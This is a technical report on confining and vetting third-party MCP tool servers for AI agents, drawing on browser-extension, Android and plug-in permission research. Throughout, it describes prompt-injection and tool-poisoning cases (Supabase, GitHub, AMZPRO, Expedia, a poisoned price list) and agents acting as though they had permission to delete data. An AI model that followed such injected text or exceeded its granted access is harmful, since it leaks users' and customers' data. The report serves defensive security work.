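# Confining third-party tool servers used by AI agents

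## What tool servers are and what they can reach

A tool server is a program that offers tools to a language model and carries out the calls the model makes. A tool may read a file, query a database or send an email. An agent is a model that works on a task by calling tools and reading their results until it has finished. People often connect agents to servers that somebody else wrote. A server that can work on a company's files or customer records can also damage or leak them. Confining a server means limiting, from outside the program, what it can read, change and contact.

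Agents usually connect to tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Before MCP, connecting M models to N data sources might have required M × N separate connectors. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) credits the protocol with removing this bottleneck. MCP's maintainers published a substantial revision on 28 July 2026 and reported in the announcement that their main development kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

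### Host, client, server and model

For example, a small online shop might use a support agent with three tool servers to answer customer emails. The first server looks up and edits records in the customer database, and the company that supplies the database runs it on its own machines. The second is a file server that a support worker downloaded to her laptop so that the agent can read price lists and fill in returns forms. The third, which also comes from an outside developer and runs on the laptop, fetches web pages, such as a courier's tracking page, and sends mail to customers.

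The host is the application that runs the agent on the laptop. It sends the conversation to the language model, which may run anywhere, and receives the model's replies. For each server, the host creates a client, a connector that communicates only with that server. The shop uses three servers, so its host has three clients. The model never contacts a server directly. Under the design in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host also decides which connections to allow, enforces security policy and handles the user's consent.

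Suppose a customer writes to ask where her parcel is. The exchange then runs as follows.

1. The client asks the database server for its tools with a `tools/list` request. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool accepts, such as an order number.
2. The host puts this list into the model's context (the text the model works from when it writes) together with the customer's message.
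3. The model replies with a request to call the order-lookup tool for a particular order number. The host can check this request, show it to the support worker or refuse it.
4. If the host lets the call through, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments, and the server queries the database.
5. The server returns a result, here the order's status and the courier's name. The host adds it to the context, and the model either answers the customer or calls another tool, perhaps the one that fetches the tracking page.

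The Model Context Protocol page on tools sets out some details of these messages that matter for confinement. The list of tools can change over time. A server may also offer different tools to callers who present different login tokens, though it must not vary the list from one connection to the next. It may respond to a call by requesting more input, such as a missing username, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached. A server can therefore show the user a question as well as send text to the model.

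The July revision also removed sessions from the protocol, so each request now carries everything the server needs to process it. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* advises clients against tying a local server process's lifetime to a single conversation. So one running copy of the shop's file server may handle requests from several customers' cases, and nobody can assume it has seen data from only one.

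### Text that reaches the model

In this exchange, the server's tool descriptions enter the model's context before the first call, and a result enters after each call. Error messages also reach the model, since the maintainers recommend that clients pass them on so that it can correct its next attempt. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 kinds of threat to MCP systems, point out that the model chooses tools based on free text that the protocol does not validate. The descriptions of individual arguments in the schema can also contain such text. Shen, Toyoda and Leung add that when a tool returns a document or a web page, the model cannot reliably distinguish the data in it from commands.

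Prompt injection exploits this weakness through text from an outside source that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. In the shop, such text might be in a customer's email, in a database field that the customer filled in, or on a web page. In a variant called tool poisoning, the text is in a tool's description or other metadata, where it can influence the model before the agent has called any tool. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency says that authentication, authorization and input validation are still necessary around these systems, but that established defences do not adequately address the new risks.

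The protocol's design does limit the text that servers receive. One of its principles is that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the full history stays with the host. However, the model writes the arguments of every call and can copy into them anything in its context, including a result from a different server. The shop's agent needs this ability to write to a customer, because it has to pass her address from the database to the mail server. A misled model can also pass along the rest of her record.

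### Local and remote servers

A local server runs on the user's machine. The host usually starts it and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output, the basic channels that an operating system gives every program. A remote server runs elsewhere, and the client reaches it over the network. Gaire and colleagues cite another writer's complaint that loose terminology blurs this distinction and misleads people about what each kind of server can access.

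Remote and local servers differ in how they get credentials and how they change. The protocol's maintainers recommend that remote servers follow its authorization framework, in which the client presents a login token, and that local servers take credentials from the environment, the settings a process receives when it starts. Schneider notes in *Why MCP security is different* that the operator of a remote server can change its tool descriptions at any time. A local server normally changes when the user installs an update, which gives the user a chance to inspect the new version, although Schneider thinks few people do.

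A remote server has no direct access to the files on the laptop. It receives the arguments of each call and can use whatever its credentials allow. But the shop gives up control over the server process and has to rely on the operator to keep its data separate from other customers' data. For this reason, the Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), guidance from an industry group, treats servers shared by many organisations separately from those that serve only one. The laptop's protection also depends on sound client software. Shen and colleagues cite a 2025 flaw in a connector package, mcp-remote, that let a malicious server run commands on the machine of anyone who connected to it. The flaw affected hundreds of thousands of developers' set-ups.

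### Four kinds of reach

A tool server's reach can be divided into four kinds, and where the server runs does not determine which of them it has. Local reads take data from the user's machine, such as documents and stored keys. Local writes change that machine by altering or deleting files or starting programs. External reads fetch data from other systems, such as a web page or a row in a hosted database. External writes change other systems or send data to them, as when the agent edits an order or emails a customer.

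External reads are hard to separate from external writes, because a program that fetches a page has to send the page's address to whoever runs the site, and an address can contain data. If a shop let its third server fetch pages from anywhere but not send mail, the server could still send out customers' details in the addresses it requested.

| Server | Where it runs | Reach its task requires | Reach if nobody confines it |
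|---|---|---|---|
| Customer database | Remote | External reads of orders and addresses; external writes to a few fields | Whatever its database login allows, possibly every table |
| Files | Laptop | Local reads of price lists; local writes to returns forms in one folder | All four kinds: any file the support worker can open or change, and the network |
| Web and mail | Laptop | External reads of courier pages; external writes in the form of mail to customers | All four kinds, including use of the shop's mail account |

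The last column follows from the fact that operating systems ordinarily run a program with the permissions of the person who starts it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, a guide that accompanies the specification, recommends that clients warn users that a local server has the same privileges as the client that launches it. The shop's file server can therefore read the support worker's private login keys and contact any address her laptop can reach, even if the only tools it lists are for price lists and returns forms, because a tool list describes what a server offers to the agent without limiting what the server's code does.

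Least privilege is the rule that a program should get only the access its task requires. The shop would follow this rule by moving each server from the last column of the table to the one before it.

### Four sources of harm

Harm can start in four places, and a measure that deals with one of them may do nothing about another.

A developer may write a server to do harm. The Coalition for Secure AI warns of servers whose names closely resemble those of legitimate ones, and Gaire and colleagues describe developers who change a tool's behaviour after people have installed it. A compromised server starts out legitimate, but an attacker later takes control of it, for example through a tampered installer or a rogue update. The code on the laptop is hostile in both cases. A developer's good reputation is some evidence against malice but poor evidence against compromise, because popular and trusted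 servers are attractive targets.

A faulty server can cause damage without an attacker. In May 2025, a flaw in how the project-management software company Asana separated its customers' data let data pass from one organisation to another through its AI integration. The Coalition for Secure AI says up to 1,000 organisations were affected. The maintainers' security guide lists both attacks and bugs in legitimate local servers as causes of irrecoverable data loss.

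Finally, a sound server can do harm when a misled agent calls it. The Coalition's example is Supabase, a database hosting company. Researchers showed that text in a support ticket could lead an AI coding tool to expose private tables through a server with direct access to the database. The server carried out valid calls. The Coalition blames the exposure on prompt injection combined with too many tools and too much privilege. The shop can change the tools and privilege more easily than what customers write. Shen and colleagues describe a similar case on GitHub, the code-hosting site, where text planted in a public repository led an assistant to extract data from private ones. A conventional sandbox did not help there, because the agent held the access and made the calls.

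This is an example of what security engineers have long called a confused deputy, a program with legitimate access that an outsider without that access induces to act on the outsider's behalf. In the Supabase demonstration, the agent could read the private tables but the writer of the ticket could not. Schneider writes that the server can have the same problem, because a tool call does not inherently identify the user behind it, so a server with broad rights may act for a user it has not identified. The maintainers' guide applies the term more narrowly, to servers that connect many clients to an outside service under one fixed identity. If such a server does not get the user's consent separately for each client, a hostile client can exploit consent the user gave earlier.

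An agent can also fail without being attacked. Gaire and colleagues distinguish attacks from such failures, which include a model inventing a tool's parameters or acting as though it had permission to delete a database. The shop's agent might mail one customer's invoice to another by mistake. The server would receive the same call if an attacker had provoked it, and limits on which calls the agent may make apply in both cases.

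### What the July 2026 revision requires

In the Model Context Protocol specification, "MUST" marks an absolute requirement and "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason. The overview gives these words their formal meaning only when they are in capitals. One of its principles is that hosts must obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool, but this "must" is in lower case, and the maintainers acknowledge there that the protocol cannot enforce the principles. The tools page uses formal but weaker wording, saying that there SHOULD always be a human in the loop who can deny calls. A host that runs some or all calls without asking anyone can therefore still conform to the specification.

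| Party | MUST | SHOULD |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls, sanitise outputs | Stay within the folders that the client lists as roots |
| Client or host | Treat tool annotations (labels such as "read-only") as untrusted unless the server is trusted | Let a person deny calls, ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, show the arguments before sending them, check results before passing them to the model, log calls |
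| Client that sets up local servers in one click (security guide) | Show the complete start command and obtain the user's approval | Run the server in a sandbox with minimal privileges |

The MCP specification imposes the security duties in the middle column. Mohiuddin therefore goes too far in writing, in an Internet-Draft (a working document for the internet's standards body), that it has no normative security requirements. But most of these duties fall on the server, which a cautious user has reason to doubt. The protocol has no mechanism for verifying that a server meets them, so a malicious server can ignore them and a faulty one can fall short without its developer noticing. Even the name a server gives for itself is unverified, and the maintainers advise against relying on it for security decisions.

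The host is responsible for the steps that would protect the shop from a bad server, and the specification mostly recommends them rather than requires them. Gaire and colleagues describe the host as the point where policy takes effect, and human approval as the main and often the only line of defence. Finding out whether a server is confined therefore means checking what the particular host and operating system do, because conformity with MCP does not guarantee confinement.

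Through the Model Context Protocol's Roots feature, a client could give a server a list of relevant folders, but the protocol never stopped the server from going outside them. The protocol's page on the feature describes these folders as "informational guidance rather than an access-control mechanism". Even so, the Coalition for Secure AI's January 2026 guidance listed Roots support among its controls, along with sandboxing and isolation.

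The July revision deprecated Roots. Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, argued that few clients and servers used it, that servers did not have to respect it, and that developers had more explicit ways to tell a server where to work. Van Gent also considered its removal a small security improvement, because Roots gives servers information about the user's file system. Existing uses will keep working for at least twelve months, and the register of deprecated features (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists July 2027 as the earliest date for a revision that removes it.

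The maintainers advise developers to specify folders in a tool's arguments, in resource addresses or in the server's configuration instead of using Roots. Like Roots, these methods identify the folders a server should use but do not confine it to them. If the shop writes the returns folder into its file server's configuration, a well-behaved server will keep to that folder, but the operating system will still let the server open the support worker's other files.

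## Permission models from browser extensions, plug-in hosts and mobile apps

Browsers, phones and desktop editors ran code from outside developers long before language models began calling tools. In several of these systems, the developer lists the access a program needs in a permission manifest, a file that comes with the program. A browser or phone refuses any protected access the manifest doesn't list, so the manifest, unlike the shop's configuration file, limits what the program can do. People have used these systems for well over a decade, long enough for researchers to measure how well the limits work and whether users read the warnings.

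### Chrome extensions

An extension adds a feature to a browser, such as ad blocking. When Google introduced Chrome's extension platform in 2009, it made developers divide each extension into two kinds of code. Content scripts read and change the web pages a user visits. A privileged part does everything else, and only this part can use browser functions such as bookmarks and history. The two run in separate processes and exchange messages. Hostile material on a web page normally reaches the content script first, and an attacker who takes over that script should gain little.

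*An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture* (Carlini, Felt and Wagner, 2012) describes two further mechanisms. An extension's page scripts run in an "isolated world", where they can see a page's content but share no variables or functions with the page's own code. The permission manifest limits the extension's privileged part to the browser functions and websites that the developer listed, and an attacker who takes over the extension cannot add to that list.

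Chrome still separates the scripts an extension runs in web pages from the rest of the extension. These scripts run in an isolated world by default, and Google's *Content scripts* explains that they can reach most browser functions only by sending messages to the rest of the extension. The example manifest in Google's *Declare permissions* separately lists the functions the extension needs from the start, the functions it may request later, the websites it needs, and the websites it may request later. A developer can name a single site or use a pattern that covers every address on the web. Chrome warns users about some permissions before installation or while the extension runs. According to *Extension Permissions*, from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, an update can add permissions only if the user agrees. An update that changes the code but needs no new permissions does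 not require the user's agreement.

Carlini, Felt and Wagner tested these mechanisms on 100 extensions, the 50 most popular in June 2011 and 50 picked at random. They watched each extension's network traffic, read its source code and built attacks to confirm suspected flaws. They found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 extensions. The popular extensions were no safer than the random ones, since 22 of them had a flaw, compared with 18 of the random ones.

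Isolated worlds worked best. Only three extensions had a flaw in a page script, although developers often made mistakes that would have caused one without this isolation. The division into two parts was less reliable. Because few page scripts were vulnerable, Carlini and colleagues took the 61 extensions whose page scripts were sound and considered what an attacker could have done by taking over those scripts. In 38% of these extensions, the page script could have made the privileged part use some or all of its permissions, because the privileged part obeyed the script's messages. AdBlock, for example, let its page script name a function for the privileged part to run. The developer meant to offer a few harmless functions, but the script could also name one that runs arbitrary code.

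Most of the serious flaws bypassed the division. Of the 50 vulnerabilities in privileged parts, 44 arose because the privileged part fetched code or data over an unencrypted connection. Five involved metadata such as page titles, which the browser delivers directly to the privileged part, so an attacker could put code in a title without going through the page script.

The permission system reduced the damage from these flaws without preventing them. Twenty-seven extensions had a flaw in their privileged part, and without permissions each would have exposed all the browser's privileges. With permissions, 12 exposed access to every website, eight exposed private data or particular sensitive sites, and seven exposed little or nothing. Carlini and colleagues recommend permissions as a second line of defence and warn against relying on them alone.

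The findings also support making precautions mandatory for developers. Thirty-one extensions had a flaw that two simple but optional practices would have prevented. Banning scripts loaded over unencrypted connections and scripts embedded in an extension's pages would have removed 47 of the 50 flaws in privileged parts. Google later made a similar policy mandatory for extensions that used newer features. The MCP specification's recommendations to hosts are also optional.

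These results apply to tool servers with two reservations. First, none of the three mechanisms restricted native programs, which about 1.4% of Chrome extensions included at the time, so Google had people review those extensions before listing them. A local tool server is closer to a native program than to an ordinary extension. Second, Carlini and colleagues assumed, as Chrome's designers had, that developers are honest but make mistakes. Heule (2015) criticises that assumption because a malicious extension can easily leak the data it has permission to read.

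An attacker who compromises an extension can use the permissions its users have already granted. In December 2024, attackers phished an employee of the security company Cyberhaven and published a malicious version of its Chrome extension under the company's name. Users received the new version as an automatic update, and it ran with the access they had given the original.

### Android apps

Android gives each app its own user ID, as if it were a separate user of the phone, so one app cannot ordinarily interfere with another (Reardon, Feal et al., 2019, *50 Ways to Leak Your Data*). On the support worker's laptop, by contrast, the file server and the web server both run under her user ID.

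An Android app needs permission to use sensitive resources such as the camera, the contacts list or the phone's location. The developer declares these permissions in the app's manifest. The user, not Android, decides whether the app needs them.

In early versions of Android, users decided on an app's permissions once, on the last page before installation, where they could accept the whole list or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) examined whether this page helped users. They surveyed 308 Android users online in September 2011, and the next month they interviewed 25 people in a coffee shop and watched them install apps on their own phones. To avoid making participants unusually cautious, they introduced themselves as computer science students and did not mention security until late in the session.

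In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. Of the 24 coffee-shop participants whose attention the researchers could assess, four looked at the permission list, ten knew about it but did not look, and ten did not know it existed. Three of those who knew about it said they had stopped reading it. Android displayed permission warnings for about 90% of apps, and one participant had stopped worrying about location access because so many apps requested it.

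Only eight of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allows. Felt and colleagues suspect that large category headings misled people. For a permission under the heading "Services that cost you money", 35% correctly chose placing phone calls, but 32% chose charging purchases to a credit card. The researchers themselves had misjudged the camera permission when they wrote the quiz, and later discovered that any app could view or edit the photo library without a permission.

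The prompts still helped a minority. Five of the 25 interviewees could describe a specific occasion when permissions had made them cancel an installation. During the exercise, 22 of the 25 read other users' reviews, and Felt and colleagues suggest that the few who understand permissions could protect others by writing about them in reviews.

Since version 6.0, released in 2015, Android has asked for sensitive permissions when an app first needs them. Users can refuse a request and keep the app. They also have more context, such as having just opened a map when the app asks for their location. The 2011 attention figures therefore do not describe current prompts. The comprehension findings may still apply, because these prompts also rely on short labels.

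Refusing an app permission protects a user only if the operating system can enforce the refusal. Reardon and colleagues ran 88,113 apps from the US Google Play store on phones that recorded what the apps sent, and looked for data that an app had no permission to obtain. They then reverse-engineered the suspicious apps to find out how those apps had obtained the data, and searched all the apps for the same code.

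In testing, 13 apps sent the phone's IMEI, a permanent identifying number, without permission, and 159 contained code that could do so. Another 42 sent the phone's network hardware address. The code for that was in 12,408 apps, 748 of which lacked the relevant permission. Five apps sent the address of the user's Wi-Fi router, which can reveal the user's location, and one read locations from the metadata of the user's photos. The counts of apps seen sending data are probably too low, because an automatic tester tapped through the apps at random and could miss features. The code counts include apps that may never run the code.

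Much of this circumvention came from libraries that developers had built into their apps. A library inherits every permission of the app that contains it, and the same library may be in many apps. When a mapping library from Baidu ran in an app with permission to read the phone's IMEI, it saved the number to the memory card, and copies of the library in other apps read it from there. Games built with the Unity engine used a system call that Android had left unguarded. In both cases the permission check worked as designed, but the data was also available by a route that the check did not cover.

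### VS Code and Figma

Plug-in hosts are applications that outside developers can extend, and their makers place very different limits on extensions. Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, runs extensions in a separate process called the extension host. This prevents a slow extension from freezing the editor, but the process has the same permissions as the editor, so an extension can read and change the user's files, contact any network address and start other programs. An extension's manifest declares the commands and menus it adds but does not restrict what its code can access.

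VS Code relies instead on the user's trust in the publisher. Since early 2025, it has asked users to confirm that trust the first time they install an extension from a given publisher. The editor can also open an unfamiliar project in a restricted mode, which disables or limits extensions that might run the project's code. This mode guards against hostile projects, but a hostile extension can ignore it.

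Figma, a design tool that runs in a browser, gives plug-ins much less access. It runs a plug-in's main code in a separate JavaScript interpreter inside the application. The code can read and edit the design document through functions that Figma supplies, but the interpreter itself has no functions for opening files or making network connections. If the plug-in needs windows and buttons, Figma displays them in a separate browser frame, which can use the network but cannot read or edit the document directly. The frame and the main code communicate by exchanging messages. If a developer lists the domains that the plug-in contacts in its manifest, Figma blocks requests to all others.

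In 2019, Figma ran plug-in code in the browser's own JavaScript engine and tried to hide dangerous functions from it. Researchers soon reported ways around this, so Figma moved the code to an interpreter built without those functions.

Figma's design limits what its plug-ins can do. A VS Code extension may need to start a compiler or search a whole project, and a Figma-style interpreter would prevent both. The shop's file server needs less freedom, but its developer wrote it as an ordinary program, so the shop cannot easily move it into a restricted interpreter.

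| Third-party code | Where it runs | What its manifest limits | What it can reach by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome extension | In the browser, with page scripts apart from privileged code | Browser functions and websites | Few sensitive functions |
| Android app | In its own process, under its own user ID | Sensitive data and devices | Its own files and whatever Android leaves unprotected |
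| VS Code extension | In a separate process with the editor's rights | Nothing on files or network | Anything the user can reach |
| Figma plug-in | In an interpreter inside the application | Network domains | The design document |
| Local tool server | In a separate process with the user's rights | Nothing, unless the host adds a manifest and enforces it | Anything the user can reach |

### ChatGPT plug-ins

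OpenAI added plug-ins to ChatGPT in March 2023. Each plug-in ran on its developer's server, as a remote tool server does. Its manifest contained one description for users and another for the model, and a separate specification listed the requests it accepted. When a user enabled a plug-in, ChatGPT put the second description and the list of requests into the model's context, and the model decided when to call the plug-in.

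Among other limits, OpenAI restricted communication to the plug-in's own root domain and required developers to build a confirmation step for requests that might alter a user's data. Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023), in *LLM Platform Security*, judged these measures insufficient. They collected 268 plug-ins from OpenAI's store on 6 June 2023 and added a few later ones. They drew on earlier research into phones, websites and household devices to list the ways plug-ins, users and the platform could harm one another. They then searched the plug-ins' manifests and specifications for signs of each kind of harm, and installed the plug-ins that looked risky to see how ChatGPT behaved with them.

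| What a plug-in could do | Plug-ins capable of it |
|---|---|
| Manipulate users, for example through misleading recommendations | 37 |
| Collect users' personal or excessive data | 35 |
| Take over a user's account with another service | 27 |
| Capture requests on a whole topic | 14 |
| Capture requests meant for another plug-in | 12 |
| Take control of the ChatGPT session | 6 |
| Take over a user's machine | 2 |

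These counts describe what the plug-ins could do. Iqbal and colleagues did not establish that any developer meant harm, and they note that bugs or poor design could explain what they saw. OpenAI replied that the issues did not pose a security risk to its platform. Iqbal and colleagues disagreed, saying the issues put users, plug-ins and the platform at risk.

Ordinary permissions would help with some of these risks. Two plug-ins for managing computers remotely needed a way to log in, and one asked users for their password or private key. A login token with limited rights could have worked without exposing the key. Another plug-in turned conversations into PDF files. In a test, it received credentials that the user had typed earlier, although its privacy policy stated that it collected no personal information. A permission could at least have made the user aware that the plug-in would receive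 the conversation.

It is harder to say what permission would have stopped AMZPRO, a plug-in for writing Amazon product descriptions. Its description told ChatGPT to reply in English. Once a user had enabled it, ChatGPT answered in English for the rest of the session, even when the user wrote in another language and never called the plug-in. The description of Expedia's plug-in told the model to use it for every travel question. When Iqbal and colleagues also enabled two competing plug-ins, ChatGPT sent their travel requests to Expedia without asking which plug-in they preferred. Both AMZPRO and Expedia needed only to have their descriptions in the model's context.

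OpenAI has since replaced these plug-ins several times. Zapier, a company that connects business software, told users of its plug-in that they could not start new conversations with it from 19 March 2024 and that existing ones would stop on 9 April. Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks, could already connect to outside services in a similar way. In October 2025 OpenAI introduced apps, with a development kit built on MCP (OpenAI, *Introducing apps in ChatGPT*). That December it began accepting submissions from outside developers and said it would review each one before listing it (VentureBeat, 2025, *OpenAI now accepting ChatGPT app submissions from third-party devs*).

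In July 2026, OpenAI merged the app directory into a new one called Plugins, according to Alpic's *In ChatGPT/Codex merge, OpenAI combines Apps and plugins, all based on MCP* (2026). These new plug-ins can bundle written instructions for the model, connected apps or both. Zapier now directs its former plug-in users to an MCP server.

The new system has more of the controls that Iqbal and colleagues wanted. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* says that installing a plug-in does not bypass the authorisation its apps require, and that a plug-in cannot use an app to reach content outside the permissions of the app's connection. In large organisations, members can create plug-ins that use MCP servers only if an administrator has enabled this. According to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*, users have been able to choose since June 2026 whether apps ask for permission always, before any change, or only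 before important changes.

Text from outside developers still reaches the model. According to the same changelog, ChatGPT began in May 2026 to read general instructions that an MCP server supplies when it connects, and to use them alongside the tool descriptions. These instructions help the model use several tools together, but they also give the server another place to put text that can influence the session.

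### What carries over to tool servers

Process isolation carries over well to local servers, because each one is already a separate process that an operating system can confine whatever its developer intended. But a Figma plug-in starts with almost no access and receives what it needs, whereas a local server starts with all of its user's access and somebody has to take it away. *Securing AI Agent Execution* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025), which adapts Android's vocabulary of permissions to MCP servers, draws a similar contrast between phones, which enforce permissions while apps run, and servers that run with few or no restrictions. If the server is remote, the shop has no process to confine and must limit the login token instead.

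Declaring access in advance also works for tool servers whose tasks are predictable. The shop's file server needs to read price lists and write to one folder, which a short manifest can state. The web server's access is harder to declare. A list of courier sites would cover parcel enquiries, but if the support worker asks the agent to compare suppliers, the server may need sites that nobody listed. Extension developers had the same difficulty. Of the 27 extensions with a flaw in the privileged part, 12 had requested access to all unencrypted websites, and a permission that broad does little to contain an attack.

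The limit must also cover every route to the data. If the shop blocks its file server from the network but lets the web server read the same folder, the two servers, if malicious, could pass data through that folder, much as copies of Baidu's library did through the memory card.

Asking the user for permission is less promising. An Android user is often using the app when a request appears, and usually answers once for each permission. An agent may call a tool many steps into a task, while the support worker is busy with another customer, and may make dozens of calls in an afternoon. If some phone users stopped reading warnings that appeared only when they installed an app, people are likely to stop reading prompts sooner when every call triggers one.

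Chrome's history also shows that a prompt's location affects its security. The Google Voice extension turned phone numbers on web pages into links and asked the user to confirm before it dialled. It put the confirmation box inside the web page, so a malicious page could trigger the button and place the call without the user. An agent's host can avoid this flaw by showing approval requests in its own window and accepting answers only from there.

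### A model that operates other servers

Chrome and Android check a request against the permissions of the code that makes it. If a game without permission to read the contacts list tries to read it, Android blocks the request. An agent's host can likewise check which server will carry out a call, but it cannot as easily determine whose text led the model to make the call.

Suppose the shop perfectly confines its file server to one folder, with no network access. A supplier then sends a price list containing a prompt injection. The file server returns the list as an ordinary result, and the model follows the injected text, looks up customer records through the database server and sends them out through the mail server. Each server has stayed within its own permissions. Tightening the file server's manifest further would not prevent this, because the injected text can direct the agent to use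 any server it is able to call.

The older systems had confused deputies too. A hijacked page script could often get an extension's privileged part to act for it, and in the Google Voice case a web page could place calls from the user's account. But those actions were carried out by fixed code, so a reviewer could read AdBlock's message-handling code and find the mistake, and the developer could correct it by accepting only a short list of messages. Nobody can inspect a language model that way to find out which text it will act on. As Iqbal and colleagues point out, conventional applications define their functions in constrained programming languages, while a model has to interpret descriptions in ordinary language and may do so too broadly or too narrowly. The shop also can't simply forbid one server's output from affecting calls to another, because its agent has to pass data between them.

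Iqbal and colleagues propose borrowing from browsers here as well. Each plug-in would run in its own sandbox and exchange information with others through a defined protocol, as web pages from different sites can exchange messages without sharing everything. AMZPRO's instruction would then have affected only its own exchanges. In the shop, the mail server's part of the conversation could receive a customer's address and order number from the database but none of the free text in her record. Somebody would have to decide in advance what may pass between servers, and the plug-ins would lose some of the flexibility of sharing one conversation. Chrome extension developers had a simpler version of this task when they wrote the messages between their own page scripts and privileged code, and more than a third of them let too much through.

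## Vetting a server before installation and after each update

Before the shop limits what an outside developer's server can reach, someone has to decide whether to run it at all. The support worker decides this when she installs her mail server and again, often without noticing, whenever the server updates. In September 2025 an update made a mail server called postmark-mcp malicious, and that case is useful for judging each step of vetting.

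### The postmark-mcp package

Postmark, a service that businesses use to send email from their software, keeps the code of its official MCP server on GitHub. According to The Hacker News (2025), a developer with the account name phanpak uploaded a copy to npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages, under the official server's name on 15 September 2025. The early versions worked as advertised, but version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, also sent the developer a blind copy of every outgoing email.

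The change was one added line. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) compares versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18 and shows no other notable difference. The line was in the code that carried out a call, so the tool's description and arguments stayed the same. After each email, the server returned a success message that named the recipient and subject but omitted the hidden copy. A support worker who approved every call by hand would have seen nothing wrong.

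Koi, the security company that discovered the change, published its report on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. The developer deleted the package after Koi contacted him, but copies already installed kept running. The next day OSV, a public database of flawed and malicious packages, added *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), which lists the package as malicious from version 1.0.16.

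The number of stolen emails is uncertain. Koi guessed that about 300 organisations used the package and that it leaked 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Koi based this on 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that a fifth were in use, but The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total. Koi also warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious. In this case the malicious version came only two days after the first upload, so the many clean versions before it were not evidence of a track record.

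### Establishing who publishes the server

The shop should find the server through a link in the service's documentation instead of searching a package library by name. Postmark gave similar advice after the incident and said it had not published its MCP server on npm before then. Checking the documentation would have exposed the impostor on the first day. Looking into the developer would have helped less, since Koi describes him as a software engineer from Paris who used his real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects.

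Knowing who published a server is little assurance that a particular release is safe, because a genuine publisher can still release a bad version. This happened to Cyberhaven when attackers took over its Chrome extension. In November 2025, OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) listed as malicious three successive versions of an MCP server package under the name of Postman, a software company.

A reviewed directory moves some of the vetting to the company that runs it. Anthropic's *Claude.ai Documentation* describes a directory of connectors, its term for MCP servers that people attach to Claude models. The directory contains connectors labelled Verified and Community. Users can add Custom connectors from outside it by entering a remote server's address or installing a local extension. Anthropic's reviewers test the design of a connector's tools, look for prompt-injection patterns and check that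 the connector works.

Such a review can catch an impostor, a poisoned description or a tool that does not do what it should, but it is less likely to catch code that behaves well during the test. Developers can also update a server after Anthropic has listed it, and the operator of a remote server can replace the program while keeping the same address. The shop can treat a label as a reason to prefer one connector over another, but a Custom connector needs all the checks that a directory would have made.

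In May 2025, Microsoft announced a registry of agent connectors for Windows. It planned to list a server only if the developer signed it, declared the privileges it needed and kept its tool definitions fixed while it was running. A signature identifies who released a program and makes the program easier to withdraw, but a developer can also sign harmful code.

### Inspecting what will run

Some hosts let a user install a local server with one click. The Model Context Protocol's security guide requires such a host to show the exact, complete command that will start the server, including its arguments. The host must also warn that this step runs code on the user's machine and may be dangerous, obtain explicit approval, and let the user cancel. The guide recommends that hosts highlight risky parts of a command, such as a request for administrator rights or access to stored login keys.

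These rules matter because an attacker can put harmful instructions in the start command, and a dialog that shows only part of the command could hide them. But the command for an ordinary package shows little more than the package's name, so the support worker could read the whole command for postmark-mcp and learn nothing about the hidden copies. The requirement also applies only to hosts that offer one-click installation, so someone who pastes a command into a settings file may see no dialog.

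To learn what the program does, the shop has to examine its code or watch it run. Source scanners read code and tool descriptions without starting the server. They can find known malicious packages, suspicious instructions in a description, and risky operations in plain code. They may miss operations a developer has disguised, or secrets the program reads only while running.

Scanners also look for different things. After the postmark-mcp incident, Snyk recommended its own MCP-Scan, which looks for poisoned descriptions and dangerous combinations of tools, but acknowledged that this attack had used a backdoor in the code. Koi's product flagged version 1.0.16 because the package's behaviour had changed since the previous release. Both companies sell security software, so they had a commercial reason to publicise the case, though the backdoor's line of code is public.

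*MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents SandScope, a program that tests a server by running it. SandScope places unique marker values in the server's environment settings, in test files and in the arguments of calls. It then starts the server, requests its list of tools and, in its deeper tests, calls those that seem unlikely to change anything. If a marker from a file or setting appears in text that the server returns to the model, the server has exposed that data. SandScope recognises markers in a few simple encodings and separately records signs of network activity.

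A test like this needs its own sandbox because it runs code that nobody trusts yet. SandScope can run some servers in a restricted WebAssembly environment, where a program can access only the files and settings the tester chooses. It runs unmodified servers as ordinary processes, which Tan and colleagues advise putting inside an operating-system sandbox.

In a test on 30 purpose-built programs, SandScope flagged 16 of the 18 that should have produced a finding and none of the other 12. The two it missed imitated malware that contacts an attacker's control server, and their output contained nothing SandScope could recognise.

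Real servers were much harder to test. SandScope completed a basic run on 35 of 91 popular MCP repositories. Of the rest, 19 failed to build, 31 failed to start properly, and six failed or timed out during calls. Dedicated servers completed the run more often (28 of 42) than projects more loosely related to MCP.

When Tan and colleagues tested the 35 more deeply, 33 ran again and 12 of those returned a marker in text the model would see. They do not count these 12 as confirmed vulnerabilities. One server, for example, had only repeated the caller's input in an error message. They also compared the stated behavior of each server's tools with the network activity they observed. Four of the 33 showed activity that one would not expect from the tools' metadata. Such a mismatch would be a useful warning about something like the shop's file server.

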